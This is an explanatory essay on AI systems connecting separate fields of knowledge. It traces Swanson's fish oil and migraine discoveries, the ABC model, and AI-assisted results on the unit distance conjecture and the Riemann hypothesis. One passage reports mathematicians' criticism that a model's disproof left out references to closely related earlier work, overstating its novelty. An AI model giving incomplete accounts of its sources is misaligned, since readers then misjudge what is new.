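# AI systems that connect separate fields of knowledge: the evidence and the misuse question

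## What a cross-domain connection is, and why specialists miss some

A cross-domain connection is a useful link between facts or methods from fields whose specialists rarely read or cite each other. Some discoveries consist of little more than connecting facts that are already in print. The standard example dates from 1986, when Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold shuts off the blood supply to the fingers. Swanson, who had trained as a physicist, ran no experiment on patients. He got the idea from reading two bodies of medical research that had developed separately.

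*EpiphaNet*, a paper on later software for the same kind of work, describes Swanson's search. He began with articles on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red cells unusually stiff. He then looked for articles on those properties of blood whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. Some of these showed that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Anyone who had read both groups of articles could have suggested giving fish oil to Raynaud's patients, but nobody had done so in print.

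### The ABC model

A decade later Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, described the general pattern, which information scientists now call the ABC model. It runs as follows:

1. One group of articles shows that a factor A changes some condition of the body, B. Fish oil (A) lowers the viscosity of blood (B).
2. A separate group shows that B has a bearing on a disease, C. Patients with Raynaud's (C) tend to have viscous blood (B).
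3. No article connects A with C.
4. A reader of both groups can propose that A might affect C, and someone can test it.

The third step needs checking, which Swanson and Smalheiser did with citations. They call two literatures complementary if together they support a conclusion that neither supports alone, and noninteractive if neither cites the other and no other articles cite the two together. Literatures that meet both conditions may contain what Swanson named undiscovered public knowledge, a conclusion that follows from published facts but that nobody has drawn in print. A rheumatologist may have had the fish oil idea in 1980 without publishing it, and no search of the literature could rule that out.

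Scattered premises are one reason knowledge goes undiscovered. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues also describe articles that no living person has read, and hypotheses that another article has already tested without anyone noticing the connection. They use the term "literature-based discovery" for searching published papers to find links that no single paper states.

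An ABC chain is only a reason to run a test. For example, reports that Raynaud's patients have viscous blood don't establish whether the viscosity causes the attacks, accompanies them or results from something else. Even if both links are causal, A's effect on B may be too weak to matter for C, or A may also act on C in the opposite direction by another route. Swanson and Smalheiser found a case of such opposing effects. Clinical evidence suggested that the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but an indirect chain in the literature suggested that it could worsen patients' cognitive problems. Only tests in patients could settle the matter.

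### What happened when doctors tested the predictions

Fish oil was soon tested in a controlled trial, and Ralph Digiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College reported early results in April 1988. Swanson presented these results as support for the method in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge* (1989).

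*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial in which 32 patients were randomly assigned to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without patients or assessors knowing which. The investigators exposed the patients to water as cold as 10°C and timed how long their fingers took to lose blood flow. In the fish oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease, benefited, but those with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies illnesses such as scleroderma, did not. Among the primary patients in whom cold had set off an attack at the start, five of 11 on fish oil no longer had one at a later visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil.

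This is modest confirmation of Swanson's prediction. The comparison of attacks rests on 20 people and a p-value of 0.05, right at the usual threshold, and the conclusion covers only some of the patients Swanson had in mind. The trial's abstract doesn't mention Swanson, and its reason for trying fish oil is that blood vessels respond favourably to it when blood runs short. The Albany doctors may well have reached the idea independently. If so, the trial still tests the prediction, but there is less reason to think specialists would never have made the connection themselves.

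Swanson's second case, from 1988, linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven intermediate facts. One was that magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity across the brain's surface that other researchers thought might play a part in migraine. By 1996, Swanson and Smalheiser had counted more than 12 research groups that reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement when patients took supplements. That is broader support than fish oil had, but the count comes from the people who made the prediction and mixes evidence of deficiency with evidence of benefit.

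### Retrieval, transfer, inference and invention

People say that a system "found a connection" when it has done one of four quite different things.

Retrieving a known link means finding a statement that someone has already written down. A search engine does this when it returns an article on fish oil and blood viscosity. This is useful, especially to someone who works in another field, but it is not discovery. Hearst (1999) pointed out in *Untangling Text Data Mining* that whoever wrote the document must already have known what it contains.

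Transferring a method means applying a technique that works in one field to a problem in another. For example, an AI system used tools from number theory to disprove the unit distance conjecture, a problem in plane geometry. The technique and the problem are both old, but showing that the technique works on the problem is new and may take a great deal of adaptation.

Swanson inferred an unstated link between magnesium and migraine from premises that were already in print. Inventing a new idea goes further, because the premises are not there to combine. For example, Einstein proposed in 1905 that two observers in relative motion can disagree about which events are simultaneous. Physicists had the puzzling experiments and much of the mathematics, but no two earlier papers yield that idea when combined.

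These categories sometimes overlap. Kepler's replacement of circular planetary orbits with ellipses looks like invention to an astronomer, but a mathematician might call it transfer, because Greek geometers had worked out the properties of the ellipse many centuries earlier. The distinctions still matter for judging AI systems because each calls for different evidence. Telling inference from retrieval requires searching for an earlier publication that states the link. Judging transfer also requires assessing how much work it took to fit an existing technique to the new problem.

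### Why specialists miss links

Swanson and Smalheiser attribute missed connections to how science grows. When a specialty becomes too large for its members to follow, it splits, and each part develops its own literature. Each researcher's reading load stays roughly constant, but as the number of specialties rises, the number of possible links between them rises much faster.

N fields form N(N−1)/2 pairs. The economist Robin Hanson uses this formula in *The Promise of Polymath LLMs*, on Overcoming Bias, to explain why learning another field is more valuable the more fields a person already knows. *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact* (2017) reports that the Web of Science, a large index of research, adds more than 1.4 million new articles a year in 251 fields. Those fields form 31,375 pairs, not counting pairs of individual findings. Most of those pairs surely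 hold nothing of interest, but nobody has the job of checking them.

Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, offers an economic explanation for why researchers don't simply learn more fields. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study for longer or narrow what they study, but either choice reduces what one person can do alone, so innovators rely more on teams. In the 2005 working paper that preceded the article, Jones tested six predictions of this model on data about individual inventors, and the evidence was consistent with all six. The model also accounts for two trends that other researchers had noticed: doctorates were taking longer and collaboration was growing.

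*Against the Burden of Knowledge* disputes this premise, arguing that a discovery can make old learning unnecessary. Once astronomers had Kepler's ellipses, they no longer needed to master the epicycles of the Ptolemaic system. This is a fair objection to the idea that the burden must always grow, and so to Jones's gloomier conclusions about long-run economic growth. It is a weaker objection to the explanation of why specialists miss connections, because a better theory of planetary motion reduces what astronomers must learn in their own field but does not give them time to read in distant ones such as haematology.

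In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues analysed 17.9 million papers from all scientific fields to study how much unusual combinations matter. They compared how often each pair of journals in a paper's reference list occurs across science with how often it would occur if citations fell at random. They expressed the difference in standard deviations, as a z-score. A high z-score marks a conventional pair, such as two leading journals in one specialty, and a negative one marks a pair that occurs less often than expected by chance. The median z-score of a paper's pairs measures how conventional the paper is overall, and the 10th-percentile score reflects its more unusual pairs.

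*How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact* reports that most science in the 1980s and 1990s was very conventional. Fewer than 4% of papers had a median score below zero, and more than half had a median above 64. Only 41% had even a 10th-percentile score below zero. The papers with the greatest impact rested mostly on highly conventional pairings but added a few unusual ones. Uzzi and colleagues found that such papers were twice as likely as others to be highly cited. Teams were 37.7% more likely than solo authors to introduce unusual combinations.

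The team figure fits well with Jones, since a team is one way to bring two specialists' knowledge into the same project. The citation result is harder to interpret, because citations measure attention rather than correctness, and researchers who read widely may write better papers for other reasons. The data also include only the combinations that somebody made, so they cannot show how many good ones nobody tried. Still, an unusual link seems to help when the rest of the work is conventional for its field, which counts against the idea of an outsider who joins two remote fields while knowing neither.

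Hanson adds some social reasons, based on experience of moving between disciplines rather than on data. Researchers in one field often know only the public version of another field's ideas, and resist a colleague who brings in the expert version. Organisers of conferences on the overlap between two subjects tend to invite the most prestigious people from each subject rather than people who work on the overlap. If Hanson is right, specialists miss some connections that someone has already found.

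### Research agents and Patel's question

A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of research, such as reading, proposing, calculating and testing, with little human direction. It is usually built on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text, including research papers and textbooks from nearly every discipline.

This breadth is the main reason to expect such systems to be good at cross-domain connections. The limits that Jones describes come from how long people take to learn. A person who spends ten years on blood vessels has not spent them on number theory, but one model can train on both, without needing the right two specialists to meet. Hanson proposes having models go through pairs of distant fields, look for contradictions between what they have learned about each, and work out a consistent view. Hanson also says that models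 may not reason well enough for this to succeed.

Earlier software left the reasoning to people. Swanson and Smalheiser's program Arrowsmith compared the titles of articles in two literatures and listed the words they shared, leaving out about 5,000 that were too general to help. A person then read the matching titles and decided whether any formed a sensible argument. Swanson and Smalheiser thought this step required a high level of subject expertise and was hard to automate because ordinary language is ambiguous. The approach did not spread far. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues count roughly 25 specific published hypotheses from a handful of research groups, and most came from specialists in the method rather than the doctors and biologists it was meant to serve. A language model can at least attempt the judgement that Arrowsmith left to its user, and an agent can also check the citations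 and run a calculation.

In an August 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, why models that had memorised nearly everything people have written had not connected any of it to make a discovery. Patel argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. This is close to Swanson's pattern, with the symptom as B.

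Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries, and thought this was mainly because models were not yet skilled enough at combining what they knew, though they could draw the connections an ordinary person draws. Amodei expected larger models to improve on this soon, especially in biology, where discovery depends more on knowing many facts than on finding a formula. Amodei admitted having no real answer for why the models' greater knowledge was not already an advantage.

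Another reply blamed the users. *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, recalls a quip from 2023: "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." A chatbot responds to the question it is given, and hardly anyone asks about two subjects that seem unrelated. By February 2025 the post's writer was less sure of this explanation, and Patel was reporting that he had received no good answers.

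*LLM Daydreaming*, a later essay by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, developed a related idea. A trained model is frozen, so it does not learn from its own attempts, and it does not think between questions, whereas people keep thinking in the background and are sometimes surprised by the result. As a remedy, Gwern suggested a program that would draw two concepts at random from a store, ask a model for a connection between them that is not obvious, have a second model score the answer, and add the good answers to the store for further combination. Nearly all pairs would yield nothing, so the search would be expensive. Gwern guessed that it would cost at most about 20 times as much as ordinary use. The guess was based on how people think, not on a trial of the method.

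The fish oil case lends this last reply some support. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (2004) ranked possible partners for Raynaud's by the number of intermediate links they shared with it, and fish oil came 1,025th. Even with both halves of the connection in memory, Patel's moderately intelligent person would still have had to pick it out from a thousand other candidates.

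The unit distance result alone is enough to overturn the premise of Patel's question, but it does not settle which reply was right. Models have become more skilled since 2023, as Amodei expected, and research agents also search far more before they answer, which is closer to what Gwern wanted. Because both changed together, it is hard to attribute the result to either one.

The same interview next covered misuse. An ability is dual-use when it can be used for both good and harm. Connecting scattered facts is dual-use because a search that can piece together a treatment might also piece together something dangerous from facts that are harmless on their own. This problem is called aggregation risk.

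Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available. Amodei used the same comparison in 2023. He showed little concern about alarming biological facts that anyone could find with a web search, and much more about help with knowledge scattered across textbooks or not written down anywhere.

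## A geometry conjecture disproved with number theory

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim about points in a plane that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The disproof relies on algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers and fractions. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof, lists earlier work that it resembles, and includes separate reflections on the result by nine mathematicians.

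### The problem and Erdős's grid

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can lie exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. Devlin, in *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem*, starts with nine points, which give 8 such pairs in a row and 12 in a three-by-three grid. For large n, a row gives n−1 pairs and a grid with unit spacing gives about 2n.

Erdős noticed that a finer grid does better, because points can then also lie one unit apart along diagonals. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* gives two examples. If the grid spacing is 1/5, two points that are a columns and b rows apart lie at distance one when a² + b² = 25. The whole-number solutions are 0 and 5, and 3 and 4. Each pair can be used in either order and in any direction, so a point well inside the grid has 12 neighbours at distance one, four along its row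 and column and eight on diagonals. With a spacing of 1/√65, the equation becomes a² + b² = 65, which has the solutions 1 and 8, and 4 and 7, so the point has 16 such neighbours.

With a finer spacing, more of those neighbours fall outside the grid, which can leave fewer pairs overall. In a 16-by-16 grid, a spacing of 1/√65 gives 912 pairs, while 1/5 gives 976. By matching the spacing to n, Erdős proved that some arrangements have at least n^(1+c/log log n) pairs, where c is a positive constant. Since log log n grows with n, though extremely slowly, the exponent falls towards 1.

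Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In the usual form of the conjecture, the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. The proven upper bounds are much weaker. Erdős showed that the count is at most a constant multiple of n^(3/2), because two unit circles cross in at most two points. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3 in 1984, and no one has lowered it since.

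Most specialists believed the conjecture anyway. Nobody had improved on the grid in 80 years, and Alon, Bucić and Sauermann had proved that the conjecture holds for almost every other way of measuring distance in the plane. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or a disproof, and Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist, believes that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. By contrast, nobody had been looking for the connection between fish oil and Raynaud's before it was found.

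### How the construction works

The Gaussian integers are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Each is a point on a square grid, a across and b up, with squared length a² + b². Some ordinary primes can be factored in this system, such as 5 = (2+i)(2−i) and 13 = (3+2i)(3−2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 always gives a number of squared length 65. For example, (2+i)(3+2i) is 4+7i, and (2+i)(3−2i) is 8−i. There are four such products, and rotating each by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° gives the 16 neighbours at distance 1 in the grid with spacing 1/√65.

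Each additional prime of the right kind doubles the number of neighbours but also increases the squared length, so the grid has to grow to hold the neighbours. Erdős's formula comes from balancing these two effects.

The model replaced the Gaussian integers with richer systems. Adding √3, for instance, gives numbers of the form a + bi + c√3 + di√3. Such systems come from number fields. The degree of a number field is the number of coordinates each of its numbers needs, which is four in this example. In a number field of higher degree, an ordinary prime can break into more factors, which gives more ways to choose among them.

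*A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, shows with a rough calculation that that alone does not help. Suppose the number field has degree D and the squared length is a product of t primes, each of about size T. If every prime breaks up as far as possible, there are about 2^(Dt/2) steps of the right length, and the arrangement needs about T^(Dt/2) points. The number of pairs is then about n^(1 + log 2/log T), where the exponent depends only on the size of the primes because D and t cancel out.

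In a fixed number field, a larger arrangement needs more primes, so T grows and the gain shrinks to zero, as it did for Erdős. The model's construction instead keeps the same primes and lets the degree of the field grow without limit, so T and the gain stay constant.

The calculation assumes that numbers factor in only one way, which fails in many number fields. In those fields the prime factors are objects called ideals, some of which correspond to no actual number. The proof therefore sorts the products of ideals into classes. If there are h classes, one of them must hold at least 1/h of the products, and comparing two products in the same class yields an actual number. Using only one class can reduce the number of products by a factor of up to h, the class number, which can be enormous. The discriminant, a measure of how complicated the number field is, limits how large h can be.

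The construction therefore needs an endless sequence of number fields in which the degree rises, the discriminant does not grow too fast and the chosen primes still break up completely. An infinite class field tower, in which each number field contains the one before, can provide such a sequence. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich gives a test for whether a tower is infinite, based on the generators of a certain group, which are its basic building blocks, and the relations between them. The tower is infinite if the number of relations is at most a quarter of the square of the number of generators. Alon and colleagues give an example with five generators and at most six relations, which is within the limit of 6.25, even after they force the prime 101 to break up at every level.

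The last stage projects points from a space of many dimensions onto the plane. The numbers in a number field of high degree form a regular lattice in that space. The construction takes the lattice points inside a bounded region and plots each one in the plane using one pair of its coordinates. No two points land on the same spot. The model used a special type of number field in which a number of length one in the plane also has length one in every other pair of coordinates. Adding such a number to a lattice point therefore usually gives another point in the region, and each such pair of points is at distance one in the plane.

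The construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. This contradicts the conjecture however small δ is. The original proof gave no value for δ, and the simplified version gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) raised the exponent to 1.014 by sharpening each step. Sawin told The Decoder, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, that this means roughly one percent more pairs each time the number of points doubles.

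The advantage appears only with far more points than anyone could draw. Erdős's formula, taken at face value with c at its best value of log 2, exceeds n^1.014 until n has about 10²¹ digits. Understanding AI shows a small arrangement built in a similar way, with 1,345 points and 5,916 pairs; an ordinary square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632 pairs. People using ChatGPT later raised the exponent to 1.0358, according to the running table *Erdős unit distance exponent*. The same table cites a calculation by Sawin that this method cannot exceed about 1.243, so closing the gap to 4/3 will require a different method.

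### How far apart the two subjects were

The disproof applied a method from number theory to a problem in geometry. How far that counts as connecting separate fields depends partly on how much contact the two fields already had.

The reflections in Alon and colleagues are evidence of a gap between geometry and number theory. Melanie Matchett Wood and Arul Shankar, both number theorists, had never come across the problem before they saw the solution. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew about class field towers, but he knew little of the problem's history. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist who works in combinatorics, had thought about the problem a little but didn't know enough number theory to assess the disproof in detail.

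Yet the two literatures were not "noninteractive" in Swanson's sense. Erdős's grid already depended on number theory. Hendrik Lenstra had used infinite class field towers to build error-correcting codes, and others had used them to pack spheres. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had published a similar way of sorting ideals into classes, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split completely. The new step was to let the degree of the number field grow in a problem about the plane. High-dimensional lattices are a natural tool for codes and sphere packings, which are themselves high-dimensional, but a much stranger one for points in two dimensions.

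Will Sawin, another of the nine, explains why even somebody who thought of number fields could have missed the answer. The natural generalisation of Erdős's grid is to choose one richer number field and take more and more of its points. This gives exactly Erdős's bound again, whichever field one chooses. A mathematician who tried degree four and then degree six would have seen no improvement, and would have had no reason to let the degree go to infinity.

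OpenAI also published a summary of the model's working, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*. The model first tries sums of arbitrary unit steps, which give only about n log n pairs, and then the corners of regular polygons, which also fall short of the grid. It tries repeated turns through a single angle, which lead back to the Gaussian integers. Then it considers that the coordinates in a best arrangement can always be algebraic numbers, possibly of enormous degree, and that the high degree might be useful. "Number fields deserve a closer look," the summary continues. On this account, the model reached number theory from inside the geometry, by considering what kind of numbers the coordinates could be, rather than by matching one subject against another. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that outside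 experts saw only an edited version of the working, so the original may have been far less orderly.

Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told the magazine that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. That seems right, and the result is better described as transfer than as invention. But because of Sawin's trap, it was also more than retrieval.

### Why specialists had missed it

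Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, argues in Alon and colleagues that a human solver would have needed to meet four conditions at once:

1. Spend significant time on the unit distance conjecture.
2. Try seriously to disprove it, although Erdős had often said that it was true.
3. Believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and spend significant time on them.
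4. Know enough class field theory to see that existing results would supply the infinite towers.

Only the fourth condition is directly about knowing a second subject, while the others concern interest, belief and the use of time. Bloom thinks the model met all four, and credits its success to patience as well as familiarity with a vast range of technical machinery.

Jacob Tsimerman came close to meeting them. At a colleague's suggestion, Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample in families of number fields of bounded degree. Tsimerman had also thought of letting the degree increase, but that is "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. There were also too many choices to make, such as how large the primes and the region should be and how much the primes should break up. Tsimerman made no progress and moved on.

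Litt offers two explanations for why a well-known problem might have a short solution that everyone has missed. The people working on it may have settled on a wrong belief or a poor approach, or the solution may need ideas from areas that most of them do not know. Litt finds both explanations uncomfortable because they suggest that the incentives to specialise have kept mathematicians from finding some good results. Litt's argument matches Swanson and Smalheiser's account of splintering specialties and adds a recent example from mathematics.

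Gowers tried to measure how hard the discovery was. His approach, which came out of discussions with colleagues at Cambridge, is to find the shortest sequence of compactly written hints from which an expert could reconstruct the proof. An expert can always replace a hint of k bits by trying all 2^k possibilities, so Gowers suggests a measure like 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to work out the proof from the hints. A surprising hint has to count for more than its length, because it changes the expert's view more.

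For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample. That is only one bit of information, but it would have been valuable to Gowers, who had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. The second hint would be to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin supplied a third, which is to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers suspects that the sequence of hints is fairly short, because so many of the ideas were already in print. Guth and Katz's proof of a related conjecture, about how few different distances n points can have, probably needs a much longer sequence.

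Gowers concludes that models may have an advantage on a particular style of problem because they have encyclopaedic knowledge and less need to ration their time. This makes them "good at finding surprising connections", provided that the proof is not too complex. Gowers calls this wild speculation, and nobody has yet computed a hint sequence for any theorem. The formula is still useful because it shows how search can replace insight. A system can make up for a missing ten-bit hint by trying 1,024 possibilities, but it has no chance of making up for a missing hundred-bit hint. Gowers also bet that progress was not about to level off, and that models would soon solve many problems that mathematicians could not easily dismiss afterwards as easier than they had looked.

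### Could people have found it?

Wood thinks experts like the paper's authors would have found a counterexample if somebody had assembled them a month earlier and they had spent as long looking for one as they later spent studying the model's.

The thought experiment gives those experts a lot of help. They already know to look for a counterexample, which is Gowers's first hint, and they were chosen for knowing the right number theory, which covers most of his other hints. Wood accepts this, and adds that without the model's proof, nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. Wood and Bloom therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both think that the mathematics was within reach and that the right combination of people and aims was missing.

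Later work supports Wood, because mathematicians used the connection quickly once they knew it was there. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that within three weeks of the announcement, Bloom, Sawin, Carl Schildkraut and Dimitri Zhelezov had disproved the sum-product conjecture for the real numbers. That conjecture, also due in part to Erdős, holds roughly that a set of numbers cannot have both few distinct sums and few distinct products. Their disproof also used number fields of growing degree. In July, *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) applied an existing construction inside such number fields to another geometry problem.

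Wood also objects that the model's proof left out references to closely related earlier work. When a human author doesn't cite a similar result, readers assume the author did not know of it, but a model has in some sense read everything. Wood told Scientific American that the omission would be "professional malpractice" in a person who knew the results. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the model's working probably shows it using the papers of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. The omission matters for judging the connection as well as for fairness, because a reader who saw only the model's paper would have overestimated how much of the argument was new.

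Wood also complains that the disproof comes with no record of the times a model has claimed a proof and been wrong, and this complaint is harder to answer. OpenAI found the disproof while testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but its announcement gives neither the size of the collection nor the number of failures. There are many Erdős problems to choose from. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom's site listed nearly 1,000 by August 2025, and 111 of them had changed from open to solved in the preceding 20 months, some because somebody had found or verified an older proof. A company that runs a model on many problems will naturally publicise the result that suits it best.

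Litt told Scientific American that the model "got lucky" in finding a case where experts had tried and missed something, though he guessed that such cases would turn out not to be rare. This doesn't weaken the proof, but estimating how often a model finds a connection of this quality would also require knowing how many attempts failed.

### Breadth, patience or doubt

The mathematicians' comments contain three possible explanations for the model's success. The first is that it had trained on both subjects. The second is that it used a lot of computation on approaches that looked unlikely to work. The third is that it treated the conjecture as possibly false and put much of its effort into looking for counterexamples. All three may have contributed, but only the first would make this result evidence of a special talent for connecting fields.

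The evidence from human mathematicians supports the other two explanations, persistence and doubt, more than breadth. Tsimerman knew the number theory and was looking for a counterexample, but lacked the willingness to continue. Gowers did not doubt the conjecture. The best support for breadth would be a geometer who searched hard for a counterexample and failed for lack of number theory. None of the nine reflections describes such a person, though someone in that position might never learn what was missing.

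Shankar observes that a significant majority of the steps in the model's working were attempts at a counterexample, which is some evidence that the model doubted the conjecture. Shankar suggests good intuition, a willingness to try long shots and a predisposition towards constructions as possible reasons. A predisposition towards constructions would not amount to doubt. Existing tools were nowhere near proving Erdős's bound, so a system that tries whatever it can make progress on would drift towards constructions whether or not the conjecture seemed likely. Devlin nevertheless counts the assumption that Erdős was wrong as one of two crucial factors, along with the effort of applying known approaches until one worked.

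After checking the proof, OpenAI tested the role of patience by giving its models the same problem with varying amounts of computing. According to Understanding AI's reading of the chart, the internal model succeeded only about half the time even with the most computing. The model had the same knowledge in every run, so knowing both subjects did not guarantee the answer. A success rate of one half also rules out a fluke on this problem, but it leaves Wood's question about all the other problems open.

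EPRINC (2026), an energy research group, says the search took about 32 hours of computing and cost about $1,000. OpenAI's announcement contains neither figure, so they deserve some caution. If they are roughly right, the search cost less than a week of a mathematician's time, and many people could have paid for it.

Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5, a model already on general sale, could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. Evidently the model already had the number theory and the skill to use it, but lacked direction. Understanding AI does not report what the hint was. A hint to look for a counterexample would suggest that the model had been missing the idea that the conjecture might be false, whereas a hint to use number fields of growing degree would have supplied the connection between geometry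 and number theory.

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos also solved the problem within days. Anthropic ran separate copies of the model in parallel, had one copy summarise their ideas, and passed the summary to further copies. Everyone involved already knew that the conjecture was false, so this did not test whether the model would doubt it. The copies often took a different route from OpenAI's model, though some reportedly found the same one.

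What's new describes a different construction, found with Mythos, that uses only number fields built from i and the square roots of ordinary primes, with no class field towers. It gives n^(1+c/log log log n) pairs, which beats Erdős's grid and refutes the stronger version of the conjecture, that the grid's rate was the best possible. But the exponent still tends to 1, so the construction does not refute the weaker n^(1+o(1)) version. Adding the towers gives the full disproof. Tao can easily imagine a history in which people or machines found the simpler construction first and added the towers later.

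Knowledge of the more distant subject therefore mattered. Among the constructions found so far, only those that use it refute the usual form of the conjecture, while the others only improve on Erdős. This doesn't show that knowledge set the model apart, because Tsimerman had it and stopped, and the model had it in every run and failed in about half. The evidence best fits the view that the problem required broad knowledge, which several people also had, and that the model's advantage over them was patience. Properly separating the effects of knowledge and patience would require comparing systems that search equally hard but differ in what they know.

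## The Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes: who supplied the connection

OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture largely on its own. Two larger results followed in autumn 2026: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down. In both, people guided the AI systems, and earlier authors had done much of the preparatory work.

Separating three kinds of work helps show who contributed what. Proposing a connection means suggesting that an idea from one field bears on a problem in another. Recognising its worth means picking it out from many suggestions as the one to pursue. Carrying it through means turning it into a finished proof or a tested treatment. Swanson proposed the link between fish oil and Raynaud's and recognised its worth, but left doctors to carry it through.

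### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the claim that the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some trivial cases. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis, if true, puts the tightest possible limit on the gap between the actual and predicted numbers of primes below a given size.

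On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that two independently written checkers had accepted it.

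The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials instead of whole numbers. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields decades ago, and Stepanov's method of proving it relies on counting the solutions of an equation. The method constructs a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution, just as (x−1)³ is zero three times over at x = 1. The number of times is called the multiplicity. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros counted with multiplicity, so if every solution is a zero of multiplicity ten, there are at most ten solutions.

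Checking multiplicity involves differentiating the polynomial. Alpöge explains that doing the same with the ordinary primes would require something like differentiating whole numbers, which has no obvious meaning. The new proof instead uses automorphic forms, highly symmetrical functions that carry information about numbers. A theta lift turns an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into one for another. Each lift in a chain acts like some multiplicity, so a long chain can replace a zero of high multiplicity.

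Alpöge came to these chains through a simpler setting, where he was trying to combine two ideas. One was a new and very short route to famous theorems about function fields, using Fourier analysis, which breaks a quantity into waves. He then guided the work to a comparable situation among the ordinary numbers, and from there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says that Claude astonished him tens of times. In the one example he gives, Claude suggested a chain of √X theta lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to X, which means a thousand successive lifts for the primes up to a million.

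*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online map of the Lean files, divides the argument into three steps:

1. The chains of lifts, along with other tools from number theory, show that certain weighted sums over primes stay below a fixed bound throughout long stretches of the number line. Each stretch runs from some large number Y to Y^(3/2).
2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would be incompatible with that bound, so there are none.
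3. A symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left of the line as well.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which is also the part Alpöge knows least well. He says that he has little mastery of the automorphic forms involved, and that where Claude was the expert, he was more or less paraphrasing a summary Claude had written.

Other mathematicians have quickly reworked the rest of the proof but not this step. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with help from several models, reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis but also leaves the arithmetic bound unproved. Many mathematicians want an explanation. Hundreds crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the mathematician Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according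 to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

Claude fairly clearly did most of the work needed to complete the connection. Alpöge is the main witness, and his incentives are mixed, because crediting Claude benefits his employer but reduces his personal credit for the most famous result in his field.

His account also describes moments of recognition, mostly his own. He writes that he immediately recognised an argument among OpenAI's results as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. That argument probably came from a model too, in which case this proof builds partly on work by a rival company's AI. Later, when a construction gave multiplicity two, Alpöge took it as a sign that longer chains would succeed.

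The record is weakest on who proposed the connection. The analogy between function fields and ordinary numbers long predates both Alpöge and Claude, and Alpöge chose to pursue it. But he writes that the Fourier ideas "led us to examine" chains of theta lifts, which leaves open whether he or Claude first thought of them. He attached a timeline starting on 6 October, but Claude compiled it. The only decisive suggestion he plainly attributes to Claude is the length of the chain, and Claude made it after the two fields had been connected.

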